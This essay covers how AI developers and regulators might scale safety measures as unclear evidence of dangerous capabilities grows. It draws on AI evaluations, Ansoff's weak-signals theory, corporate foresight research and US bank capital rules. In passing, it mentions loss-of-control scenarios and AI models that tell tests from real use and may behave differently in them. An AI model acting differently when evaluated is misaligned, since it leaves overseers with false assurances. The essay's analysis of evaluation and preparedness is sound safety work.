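# Acting on unclear early evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

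## Why evidence of dangerous capabilities comes late and unclear

A graduated response to dangerous AI is a policy of strengthening safety measures as the evidence of danger grows. Developers and regulators can use it while that evidence is still unclear. Companies test their most advanced AI models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and the tests often give a hint of such an ability many months before anyone can prove or disprove it. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Governments usually have less of the evidence than the companies do.

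### Models, capabilities and thresholds

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A single one can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text. Developers train a network with billions of adjustable connections and then find out what it can do, rather than programming in each ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, explains that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model. A model's abilities also keep changing after the initial training, as developers refine it or let it use more computing power on each answer.

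A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could lead to severe harm. Most of the concern falls on four areas. A model might guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems unaided. It might automate AI research, which would speed up progress in every other area and leave people less time to react. The fourth area, loss of control, is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The relevant capabilities are those that would make this possible, such as working for long periods without supervision. As a threshold for severity, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

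Developers look for these abilities with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the usual procedure. The developer picks tasks that represent a particular kind of misuse and tries to get the model to score as high as possible on them. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards. The tests range from exam questions to laboratory trials lasting months.

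A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches that threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea and later joined the AI company Anthropic, gave the example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment of a model that can guide a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so, and delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree to the same commitment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the tests behind these commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts. Bengio and colleagues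 count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the measures in those frameworks are if-then commitments.

### The evidence dilemma

An if-then commitment settles what a company will do once it knows that a model has reached the threshold, but it is hard to know when that has happened. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, so policymakers have to choose before the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may come first. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

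Shah and colleagues use the same phrase for the problem developers face. With severe harms, a developer cannot wait for a few to happen before deciding what to do, so it has to research and prepare safeguards before it has clear evidence of the capabilities they are meant for. Shah and colleagues favour preparing early, but they prioritise risks where they can foresee how the capability might arise and leave the more speculative ones to future research.

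Their plan also assumes, as any graduated response must, that general capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If so, a weaker form of a dangerous capability should usually appear before the full one, and there will be something to respond to. The time between the two could still be short. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will accelerate AI research, in which case a model line could pass through several stages in very little calendar time. Mengesha and colleagues are less confident that growth will be smooth, and count the abrupt emergence of capabilities among the reasons why AI is hard to predict.

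### Why proof is slow

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That was a precursor signal, an observation that suggests a dangerous capability without proving it. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, it remained unclear whether such a model would enable novices to do laboratory work they could not do without it. The research group Active Site ran an uplift trial to find out, which is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The results came only in February 2026 and did not settle the question, for reasons that also apply well outside biology.

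Evidence comes late and unclear partly because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons. That experiment, as Karnofsky's primer describes it, would give determined, reasonably talented people without expertise some basic equipment and a model, tell them to produce and release a biological weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a group without the model. A government also can't wait for real cases, as it can with lesser harms, because the first incident involving a weapon capable of killing on a large scale could itself be the catastrophe. By contrast, Karnofsky notes in the *Sketch* that if a model made fraud easier, the early incidents might push banks to improve their detection before the losses grew too large.

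The Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a safe substitute. Its 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one commonly used in laboratories, carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had frontier models. Participants did not have to acquire the materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These simplifications are sensible, but they make the result a less direct measure of the danger.

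Evidence also comes late because studies take time. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025. Participants got access to two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August, when most of the sessions were over. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

Medicine, where researchers have published many more studies of AI, gives some idea of the usual delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the model in the median randomised trial was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. According to an estimate in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the length of task that the best models complete half the time has lately doubled about every four months, which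 would mean about five doublings in 21 months. This comparison is rough because medical trials and task lengths measure different things, but it suggests that the most rigorous studies tend to describe models that developers have since replaced several times, while quicker studies cover newer models but provide weaker evidence.

Evidence that a model is harmless also goes out of date faster than evidence that it is dangerous. A finding that an old model was harmless is weak evidence about its successors, whereas a finding that it was dangerous probably still applies to them, unless their developer has removed the ability. Even surveys of the evidence go out of date quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains why the International AI Safety Report began issuing updates between its yearly editions in 2025.

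Results also depend on what a test measures. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of participants with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This offers little reassurance about o3's alarming score, because only nine people finished in all, too few to compare the groups. The trial's planners had expected 40.4% to finish with AI and 18.8% without it. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with completion rates this low had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not by statistically significant margins. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about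 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

A different stand-in gave a very different result in the same month. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on tasks done entirely on a computer from about 5% to over 17%, a statistically robust effect. Both results can be right, because knowing what to do and managing to do it are different skills. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Neither result shows how much more likely a real attack becomes, which is what a decision about release depends on.

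Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Exam-style tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Tests could also miss a dangerous capability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and may behave differently in the two. Harder tests help only up to a point. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the most demanding tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Failure would give real reassurance, but a model that passed might still not be dangerous outside the test, and there would be no practical way left to find out.

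Developers can spend a long time unable to show that a model's risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest model was low. More than nine months later, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the company's safety policy. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

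### Three policies

A developer or regulator in the grey zone can wait for proof before acting. This minimizes false alarms (responses to a danger that was not there) and avoids needless restrictions on useful products, but it risks a missed alarm (a failure to respond to a danger that was there). A strict version of this policy would have called for no special measures for o3 in early 2025, and none after the trial, since the trial did not provide proof.

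The opposite policy is to respond fully to the first hint. Under that policy, OpenAI would have withheld or tightly restricted a widely useful model because of an exam score whose meaning was still in dispute a year later. Frontier models are improving so fast that such hints are likely to be frequent, and if a developer treats every one as an emergency, people may stop listening to it. Karnofsky worries that even one company's pause before the evidence was compelling would mostly look like crying wolf.

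If-then commitments do not by themselves determine whether a company waits for proof or acts on the first hint. That depends on how much evidence the company requires before it treats a threshold as crossed. Requiring a demonstrated capability in effect means waiting for proof, while leaving a wide buffer and acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near moves a company towards acting on the first hint. Several developers leaned towards the latter in 2025, when they applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed the threshold.

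The remaining policy is to scale the response to the evidence, starting with light, reversible measures when it is weak, adopting more burdensome ones as it gets stronger, and relaxing them if it doesn't hold up. In 1975, the business strategist Igor Ansoff proposed something similar for companies facing vague signs of change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a related approach, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties openly and revise their controls as they learn more.

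This is hard to object to in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can carry it out. The early signals have to indicate something about how great the danger is, and somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies which measure. The measures must also be ready within the lead time, the interval between a signal and the harm it points to, which may be short. Mengesha and colleagues add that political disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action altogether. A policy with many steps gives the parties more chances to disagree, though less is at stake each time.

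## Ansoff's rule: match the response to what is known

In 1973 a small group of oil-producing countries cut production to put political pressure on the developed world. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) reports that the embargo surprised even experts who had foreseen higher oil prices, and that it grew into a global recession. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. A lack of such systems had been the usual explanation for similar surprises, which had hit large companies one by one since the early 1950s, but it could not explain why these firms were caught out.

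Igor Ansoff (1918–2002) was a Russian-American mathematician who became one of the founders of strategic management, the study of how firms set and change their long-term direction. He thought the planning systems had failed because they needed specific information. To draw up a strategic plan, a manager has to know what the threat is, what the firm could do about it and roughly what each option would cost and earn. A sudden change may arrive before that information does. Managers couldn't plan with anything vaguer, so firms tended to ignore vague warnings until they became specific.

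Ansoff's solution was to start from what the firm already knows and ask which decisions that knowledge can support. Ordinary planning works the other way, starting from a decision and looking for the information it requires. *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* ("Strategic management and the concept of 'weak signals'"), by the early critic Ulli Arnold, is the source of this description and summarises the idea clearly before attacking it (Arnold, 1981).

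### Five states of knowledge, six responses

Arnold worked from *Managing Surprise and Discontinuity* (reprinted in 2012), a version of the argument that Ansoff published in 1976. It divides a firm's knowledge of a coming threat into five states:

1. **Sense of threat.** Managers are convinced that some break with the past is coming but cannot say what.
2. **Source.** They know where it will come from.
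3. **Concrete form.** They can describe the threat itself, including how grave it is and when it is likely to strike.
4. **Possible responses.** They know what the firm could do about it.
5. **Outcomes.** They can estimate the results of those responses.

The same scale applies to opportunities. Ansoff calls a signal weak as long as it is too incomplete for the firm to estimate the impact accurately or work out a full response. On this scale, the virology score of OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 fell between a known source and a concrete threat. People knew which kind of model and misuse to worry about, but not how serious the danger was or when it might arrive.

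Ansoff then distinguished three kinds of response, each of which a firm can direct outward, at its relations with its surroundings, or inward, at its own organisation. Awareness means finding out more, by monitoring the environment (outward) or working out where the firm is strong or exposed (inward). Flexibility means making the firm less vulnerable to a range of possible events, for instance by spreading its sales over several markets (outward) or buying machinery that can switch between products (inward). Direct action means building the capabilities needed to respond to one particular threat (inward) and carrying out that response, such as launching a product or leaving a market (outward).

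In a later matrix, Ansoff ordered these responses from surveillance to full action and marked a feasible region that widens as the signal gets stronger. The following table lists what a firm has to know before each response makes sense.

| Response | Sense of threat | Source | Concrete form | Possible responses | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward awareness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
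| Inward awareness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outward flexibility | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inward flexibility | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inward action | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Outward action | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The boundaries are less strict than a table suggests. A firm that only senses a threat can still hold extra cash, which is a crude form of flexibility. A firm can also take external action on a threat without comparing its options, though that is closer to gambling than to planning.

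One of Ansoff's examples of strategic surprise was the American car industry. In an invented example of how his scheme would work, a Detroit carmaker around 1970 earns most of its money from large cars that use a lot of petrol. Its managers sense that the stable conditions of the past two decades cannot last. All they can usefully do at this point is read more widely and list what their profits depend on, with cheap petrol near the top. A year later they see that the threat comes from the oil-exporting countries, which are becoming more assertive. They still know too little to justify a new model, but they have reason to choose factory equipment that can also build small cars and to look for a foreign partner that already makes them.

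Once the managers can describe the threat as a supply cut that doubles the price of petrol within about two years, it makes sense to start designing a small car and training people to build it. They make the large outward commitment, switching production and marketing to small cars, only after comparing it with the alternatives. If they can also forecast sales and profits, they can use ordinary strategic planning.

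The early steps are useful even if the managers have the wrong threat in mind. Flexible equipment would also help if tastes changed or a foreign competitor arrived. A small-car programme is a bet on one particular future, so the firm delays it until it knows more.

### The timing argument

The firm would need none of this if it could wait until it knew everything. But it can wait for a given state of knowledge only if it will still have enough time to respond when it gets there. Suppose a threat develops as follows (the figures are again invented).

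| State reached | Months left | Months left if change is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of threat | 60 | 30 |
| Source | 42 | 21 |
| Concrete form | 24 | 12 |
| Possible responses | 12 | 6 |
| Outcomes | 6 | 3 |

At the slower pace, a firm that needs ten months to respond can wait until it knows its possible responses, but not until it can fully forecast their outcomes. At the faster pace, it has to start as soon as the threat is concrete. If the firm has meanwhile grown larger and more cumbersome and now needs eighteen months, it has to start when it knows only the source of the threat.

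*Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) summarises Ansoff's argument. He expected organisations to have less time to react while they became more complex and needed more time, which would force them to start responding when they knew less and less.

A firm need not make its biggest commitments early, because its own response time is one of the few quantities here that it controls, and the cheap measures can shorten it. If flexible equipment and some advance training bring the eighteen months back down to ten, the firm in the faster world can again put off the expensive decision until the threat is concrete. Being able to wait in this way is much of the value of acting early on a weak signal.

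Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, turned this into a choice between three ways of running a firm. Under periodic planning, a firm reviews its strategy on a fixed calendar. Under the other two, it deals with each issue in "real time", as it comes up, either waiting for strong signals or starting from weak ones. The timing argument suggests that a firm should use the least demanding method that leaves it enough time to respond. A slow change in the age of its customers can wait for the annual plan, but a threat that could mature between planning rounds needs a real-time response. Ansoff meant weak-signal management to supplement conventional planning for firms in fast-changing surroundings, so a firm can use both.

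### How signals get lost inside an organisation

So far this section has treated the firm as if it were one person who either knows something or doesn't. In *Implanting Strategic Management* (1984), Ansoff described three filters that information has to pass through before a real organisation acts on it. The surveillance filter is the set of methods the firm uses to observe its environment, and it excludes whatever those methods don't cover. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs and past experiences managers use to interpret the information that gets through. The power filter comes from managers' motives. Managers who would become less important if a change turned out to be real try to ignore or delay the information about it. According to Ilmola and Kuusi, these are usually the people who represent the organisation's traditions.

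Van Veen and Ortt give an example of a signal that passed the surveillance filter but was then rejected. Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, saw a video of the first iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the new subscription model that would get it widely adopted. Microsoft's surveillance had worked, and more of it would not have helped.

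The filters complicate the rule of matching the response to what the firm knows, because people in the firm may know very different things. An engineer may be able to describe a threat in detail while the board is only vaguely uneasy about it. The board controls the expensive measures, so the firm will respond as if it knew only what the board knows.

Widening the filters also lets in more noise. Ilmola and Kuusi distinguish a filter's width, the variety of signals it lets through, from its depth, how thoroughly people analyse them. They proposed that asking staff open-ended questions would increase width, while group discussion would increase depth but reduce width, since groups tend to settle on a shared interpretation. They tested these ideas during a strategy exercise at a global energy company in 2004. Employees submitted observations anonymously, and each respondent then judged the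 relevance of 40 of them, chosen at random. Ilmola and Kuusi concluded that the aims of the exercise and the scanning method had a major effect on the results.

Employees can get an opportunity past the power filter through what Ilmola and Kuusi call bootlegging, in which a few enthusiasts work on an idea without their managers' full knowledge until its promise is clear. This seems harder to do with threats, because an employee who fears that a product is dangerous can quietly collect evidence but can't withdraw the product without managers knowing.

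### Are weak signals visible only in hindsight?

Arnold concluded that the doctrine leads into a dead end at the decisive point. One reason was that Ansoff had never properly defined a weak signal and had illustrated the responses with historical cases. Once an oil embargo has happened, it is easy to pick out the events that pointed to it, but at the time they were mixed in with countless others that pointed nowhere. Arnold argued that if people can identify weak signals only after the fact, an early-warning system built on them will give its warnings too late.

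The complaint about definitions was fair. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, a sympathetic review, agree that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Some later definitions are just as open to the hindsight problem. Ilmola and Kuusi adopt the futurist Michel Godet's definition of a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor of change that "will constitute a strong trend in the future". Nobody can apply that definition in the present, because it requires knowing which factors will become strong trends.

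Other definitions avoid the problem by describing how a signal looks to the observer instead of what happens later. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, uses a definition by the futures researcher Elina Hiltunen. She defines a weak signal as something that has already happened, seems strange or even ridiculous to the observer, and could be a sign of a bigger change. An observer can check all of this at the time, whether or not the bigger change follows.

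Van Veen and Ortt took a more systematic approach and reviewed 152 papers. Of these, 68 described what a weak signal was, but the most popular description appeared only five times. Combining the most common keywords gave "an emerging phenomenon with significant impact", which fits strong signals just as well. They then grouped the keywords statistically and defined a signal as weak when it is distant from the perceiver's frame of reference. In the 1980s, for example, the internet was a weak signal to almost everyone except the people building it, for whom it was strong. Rossel's *Weak signals as a flexible framing space for enhanced management and decision-making* (2009) had similarly treated the analysis of weak signals as a matter of framing.

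These definitions resolve part of Arnold's objection. A firm can tell at the time that it is looking at a weak signal, but it still can't tell whether the signal is worth anything, and under such broad definitions most won't be. A graduated response can still work if the first measures are cheap enough. Suppose one signal in fifty points to a real threat and a first inquiry costs $20,000. The firm then spends $1 million on inquiries for every real threat it catches early, which is worthwhile if catching the threat early saves more than that. The strength of the hindsight objection therefore depends on costs and error rates, which someone can at least investigate.

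Ansoff's older scale is still more useful than the newer definitions for deciding how much to do. The newer definitions measure a signal's distance from the observer's frame of reference, or how foreign it is to them, which is different from how much anyone knows about the threat. A biosecurity expert is quite familiar with the idea that an AI model might help someone make a virus, so o3's score would count as a fairly strong signal on van Veen and Ortt's scale. Yet nobody could have planned a full response and estimated its results. Distance is better at explaining why people overlook things, which makes it a refinement of the mentality filter.

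Ansoff described signals that grow stronger as more information comes in, but Van Veen and Ortt argue that a signal can also weaken when people combine it with other observations and the resulting pattern is harder to interpret. The Active Site laboratory trial somewhat weakened the signal from o3's score in this way. Ansoff's five states also describe only a threat that turns out to be real. They include no state in which managers discover that there was no threat, so anyone who wants to use them for a graduated response has to add a way to scale the response back.

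Research on managers has also done little to settle whether weak signals stand out at the time. In *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis*, Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2018) complain that earlier studies rarely checked whether the managers involved had perceived the signals as weak. They did check, but by interviewing 13 successful Dutch top managers about past episodes. The managers already knew how those episodes had ended, so they were poorly placed to say how clear the signals had been at the start.

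### Is "watch more closely" circular?

When knowledge is vaguest, Ansoff recommends awareness, which includes monitoring the environment and analysing threats and opportunities. Arnold called this circular, because Ansoff's aim was to make weak signals useful for strategy and the strategy he recommends is to look for signals.

This criticism is right about general vigilance. A manager who reacts to a vague worry by telling everyone to stay alert has changed very little. But a firm can also learn from a signal where to look, and then its monitoring changes. Once the Detroit carmaker knows that the threat lies with the oil exporters, it can assign someone to that question full time and decide beforehand which developments would make it buy the flexible equipment. Ansoff wrote of amplifying weak signals, and the idea is still in use. *Building Hyper-Awareness* (2023), an article in the California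 Management Review, is about ways to do it. The uplift trial that followed o3's score amplified a signal in this way, through a costly experiment aimed at one specific doubt. Monitoring breaks the circle when the watchers have a definite question and the firm has decided what it will do with the answer. Without those, a firm can easily do nothing and call it monitoring.

Arnold also pointed out that people need some idea of what might happen before they can pick a signal out of the noise. This objection has no complete answer. It matters less for dangers that AI developers already list, such as biological weapons, but a list doesn't protect against dangers nobody has thought of.

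### Attention, cost and motives

Arnold also thought that Ansoff was in effect recommending a permanent awareness of crisis, which people would come to regard as normal. Even a driver who is concentrating hard and ready to brake eventually becomes inattentive. A graduated response is less likely to cause this because most signals trigger only a small inquiry, but that advantage disappears if measures accumulate and nobody lifts them.

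Arnold also complained that Ansoff recommended flexibility without examining how it affects costs and the organisation's structure. This is a serious omission, because the whole argument for acting early depends on early measures being cheap. Awareness is usually cheap, but flexibility often isn't. Equipment that can make two products tends to cost more than equipment that makes one, and a second supplier may charge more than the first. A firm that buys flexibility against every source of threat it can name may spend more than it would have lost.

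Arnold accused Ansoff of assuming that managers can process unlimited information and sincerely want to use it for the organisation's goals. Arnold argued that managers have goals of their own and that vague information gives them room to pursue these. Ansoff largely allowed for this in his 1984 description of the mentality and power filters. However, recognising that a powerful manager is suppressing a warning does not get the warning through.

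Arnold wanted strategy to centre on goals, with management defining what it wants to achieve and building agreement around it instead of reacting to whatever problem the latest signal points to. Clear goals would not have warned anyone about the oil embargo, but a firm needs them to use a warning, because it has to know what it is trying to protect before it can decide how many false alarms are worth one avoided disaster. Ansoff measured success first by growth and then by profit and loss. These measures are reasonable for a carmaker worried about its sales, but they leave out harm to people outside the firm.

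### How much time is left?

The timing argument works only if the firm has some idea of how long it has. Managers would use this lead time to decide when to stop gathering information and act. Arnold observed that they would therefore have to determine it in advance, and that Ansoff does not explain how.

This is the most serious objection, and Ansoff's own scale strengthens it. On that scale, managers learn the timing of a threat only when it becomes concrete. While they have only a sense of threat or know only its source, they can't tell whether they have time to wait. The invented table listed the months left, which a real firm in those states would not know. For example, even the experts who expected oil prices to rise did not foresee the embargo.

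The best reply is that a firm can take the early steps without knowing when the change will come. It can usually estimate how long its own response would take, and it can begin with whatever takes longest to prepare, provided that this is cheap and would be useful in several possible futures. *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an article on Ansoff's legacy, interprets all of his work this way, emphasizing readiness to detect and respond to change rather than forecasting it. Ansoff also admitted that even the best advance effort would not prevent every surprise, and he recommended that firms also prepare to manage crises as a backup.

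Ansoff's scheme works well for awareness and for the cheaper kinds of flexibility. It helps much less with a measure that is expensive and slow to put in place, where the evidence dilemma remains. The firm needs at least a rough range for the time left and has to revise it as the evidence changes. If it overestimates how long it has, it can follow every step of the scheme and still have the measure only partly in place when time runs out.

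## How graded responses have worked in firms, banks and natural hazards

Ansoff illustrated his scheme with historical cases, which don't show whether firms that follow it do better. Later researchers have mostly studied how firms notice early signals, usually by asking managers. Banking and natural hazards provide something closer to a test of graduated responses, because officials there have used written scales for years and outsiders have counted the outcomes.

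### Firms that look ahead

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) examines whether looking ahead improves firms' financial results. In autumn 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed large European multinationals about their corporate foresight, meaning the practices a firm uses to spot change and decide how to respond. They then compared the answers with the firms' financial results in 2015. Of the 467 firms invited, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. Profit figures were available for 70 of these and stock market values for 42.

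Rohrbeck and Kum rated how developed each firm's foresight practices were and how much foresight it needed, given how complex and volatile its surroundings were. They called a firm "vigilant" if the two matched, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had too little foresight, and "neurotic" if it had more than it needed. Vigilant firms made up 36% of the sample. Seven years later, they made up 63% of the top performers in their industries by profitability and 24% of the bottom performers. The market value of vigilant firms had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole sample.

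These are large differences between small groups. If the top and bottom groups each held about a fifth of the 70 firms, the gap between 63% and 24% comes to five or six firms. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any such difference above 15% as significant, a rule of thumb rather than a statistical test. The ratings came from managers in innovation, market research and foresight, so some of them were rating their own work. Any firm that collapsed or was bought before 2015 would probably be missing from the results. When Rohrbeck and Kum looked for causes, they examined only firms that had followed the predicted pattern, so they learned nothing about vigilant firms that did badly.

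In the 2008 data, by contrast, the best performers were less well prepared than the worst. Rohrbeck and Kum argue that this counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that well-run firms have both good foresight and good profits. They are probably right, but it also complicates another of their findings, that 40% of vigilant firms moved up a performance group while only 9% of the others did. Firms that are performing badly often recover somewhat whatever they do, and they have more room to rise.

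The neurotic firms are the most relevant to a graduated response. Their profitability was 37% below that of the vigilant firms and no better than that of the vulnerable ones, and their market value shrank by 6% on average. This suggests that too much vigilance can cost a firm as much as too little, but the evidence is weak because probably only about seven of the 42 firms with market values were neurotic.

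Other work on vigilant companies is less informative about results. *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by George Day and Paul Schoemaker, draws on research on 118 companies. It concludes that the most vigilant ones differ from the rest less in their tools than in how systematically they decide where to look and how to explore. In one example, a car insurer noticed that customers were leaving and later coming back. Its managers assumed that the price was too high, but lapsed customers told them that competitors offered more flexible terms and that some people only wanted cover for a short time. The insurer developed short-term policies in response. Its inquiry cost little and spared it a needless price cut. However, the article does not explain how Day and Schoemaker chose the 118 companies or measured their vigilance, and it gives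 no results for the whole group.

Day and Schoemaker (2019) did publish numbers for a separate survey of 345 leaders of international companies, American credit unions and foundations, in *Determinants of Organizational Vigilance*. They report that four attributes, above all investment in foresight, explained close to half of the variation in how vigilant organisations were relative to competitors. Both the attributes and the vigilance scores came from the leaders' answers, so leaders with a flattering view of their own organisation could produce much of this correlation. The survey also gives little evidence on whether vigilance helps organisations, because vigilance was the outcome being explained.

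*Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* (van Veen and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of successful Dutch managers, reports that they deliberately put off judging a weak signal until they had discussed it with other people, and that some looked for signals that did not fit their existing beliefs. Besides hindsight, the study has a problem of selection. The interviewer asked about information that had led to significant action, which left out every signal that a manager had ignored. The sample also left out managers whose companies had done badly, and they may have the same habits.

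Ilmola and Kuusi avoided some of these problems in an exercise at an energy company by assigning people to groups at random and recording the signals as they came in. They divided 170 managers and senior experts into four groups. Two groups got an open question about challenges to the company's strategy, and the other two got a narrower one about new opportunities. Of the 170, 130 people submitted a total of 342 signals. The narrower question drew about 27% fewer signals, but they found only weak support for their prediction that the open question would also bring in a wider variety.

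The groups then developed some of the stranger signals into descriptions of possible futures. People working online covered an average of 8.7 issues in each description. A group that met for two workshops covered only four, partly because it deleted whatever did not fit, but it argued for the remaining points in more detail. An organisation could plausibly lose a weak signal this way without anyone deciding to reject it. The evidence is thin, because each method was tried by a single group in a single company, and the fourth group's results were unusable because its task changed during the study. Ilmola and Kuusi also acknowledge that an ideal study would have followed the signals through to the company's strategy and performance.

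The study that comes closest to a graduated response is *Building Hyper-Awareness*, which describes an unnamed German mobility company. Before investing in a new technology, the company ran a small, time-limited trial with a start-up. The article analyses 139 of these trials and 15 interviews with executives. About 15 innovations, roughly one for every nine trials, ended up in the company's products, services or processes. One trial of software that finds tiny defects in assembly data succeeded technically, but the company went no further because too few of its production lines could use it. In another, users liked a virtual-reality entertainment system for cars, but the department in charge did not pursue it. Top management saw the results a few months later and decided to invest.

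So the trials let the company learn more before committing itself, and let it stop. We can't tell how much they helped, because the article doesn't compare these signals with ones the company handled differently, or measure the company's performance. One of the article's three authors also works for the company. The trials were mostly about opportunities, and a carmaker that misses an opportunity loses some sales, which is much less serious than missing a dangerous capability.

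None of this research compares firms that scaled their response to the evidence with firms that waited for proof or reacted fully at once. Most of it is about noticing signals, and it gives some reason to think that doing so is useful. Places where a rule sets the action required at each step are a better source of evidence on the response.

### Banks and the late trigger

American bank regulation has had such a rule since 1991. Many savings institutions had failed in the preceding years, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too timidly. Congress responded by requiring "prompt corrective action", under which regulators sort banks into five categories and impose stricter measures as a bank drops from one to the next. The categories depend on capital, which is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Capital absorbs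 losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures deposits.

The table shows the rule as it stood in 2011, with two of the main capital ratios.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
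| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | Any | 2% or less (on a narrower definition of capital) | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tracked the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Of the rest, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks, and only 30 had recovered.

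The rule's main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, but all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed so abruptly that they never entered the process, and their median loss was similar, at 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

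This test is weaker than it looks because the 25 banks were a small group, tended to be larger, and may have failed for different reasons, such as a sudden shortage of cash. It also didn't include a banking system that lacked the rule. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well clear of the thresholds. If so, much of the rule's benefit would be in banks that never entered the process, and this comparison would miss it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and attributed its limited effect to its reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn.

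A bank's capital is a late signal of trouble because borrowers stop paying and earnings fall before losses reduce it much. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which left little time for a recovery plan. GAO tested other indicators, including the share of loans in trouble, the share of assets the bank could sell quickly and how concentrated its lending was. These gave warning one to two years ahead. GAO's model put the chance of failure within a year, as of early 2008, at about 20% for banks that later failed without ever triggering the rule, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO took most of the indicators from 1990s research rather than picking them with hindsight, but it fitted the model to data from the crisis.

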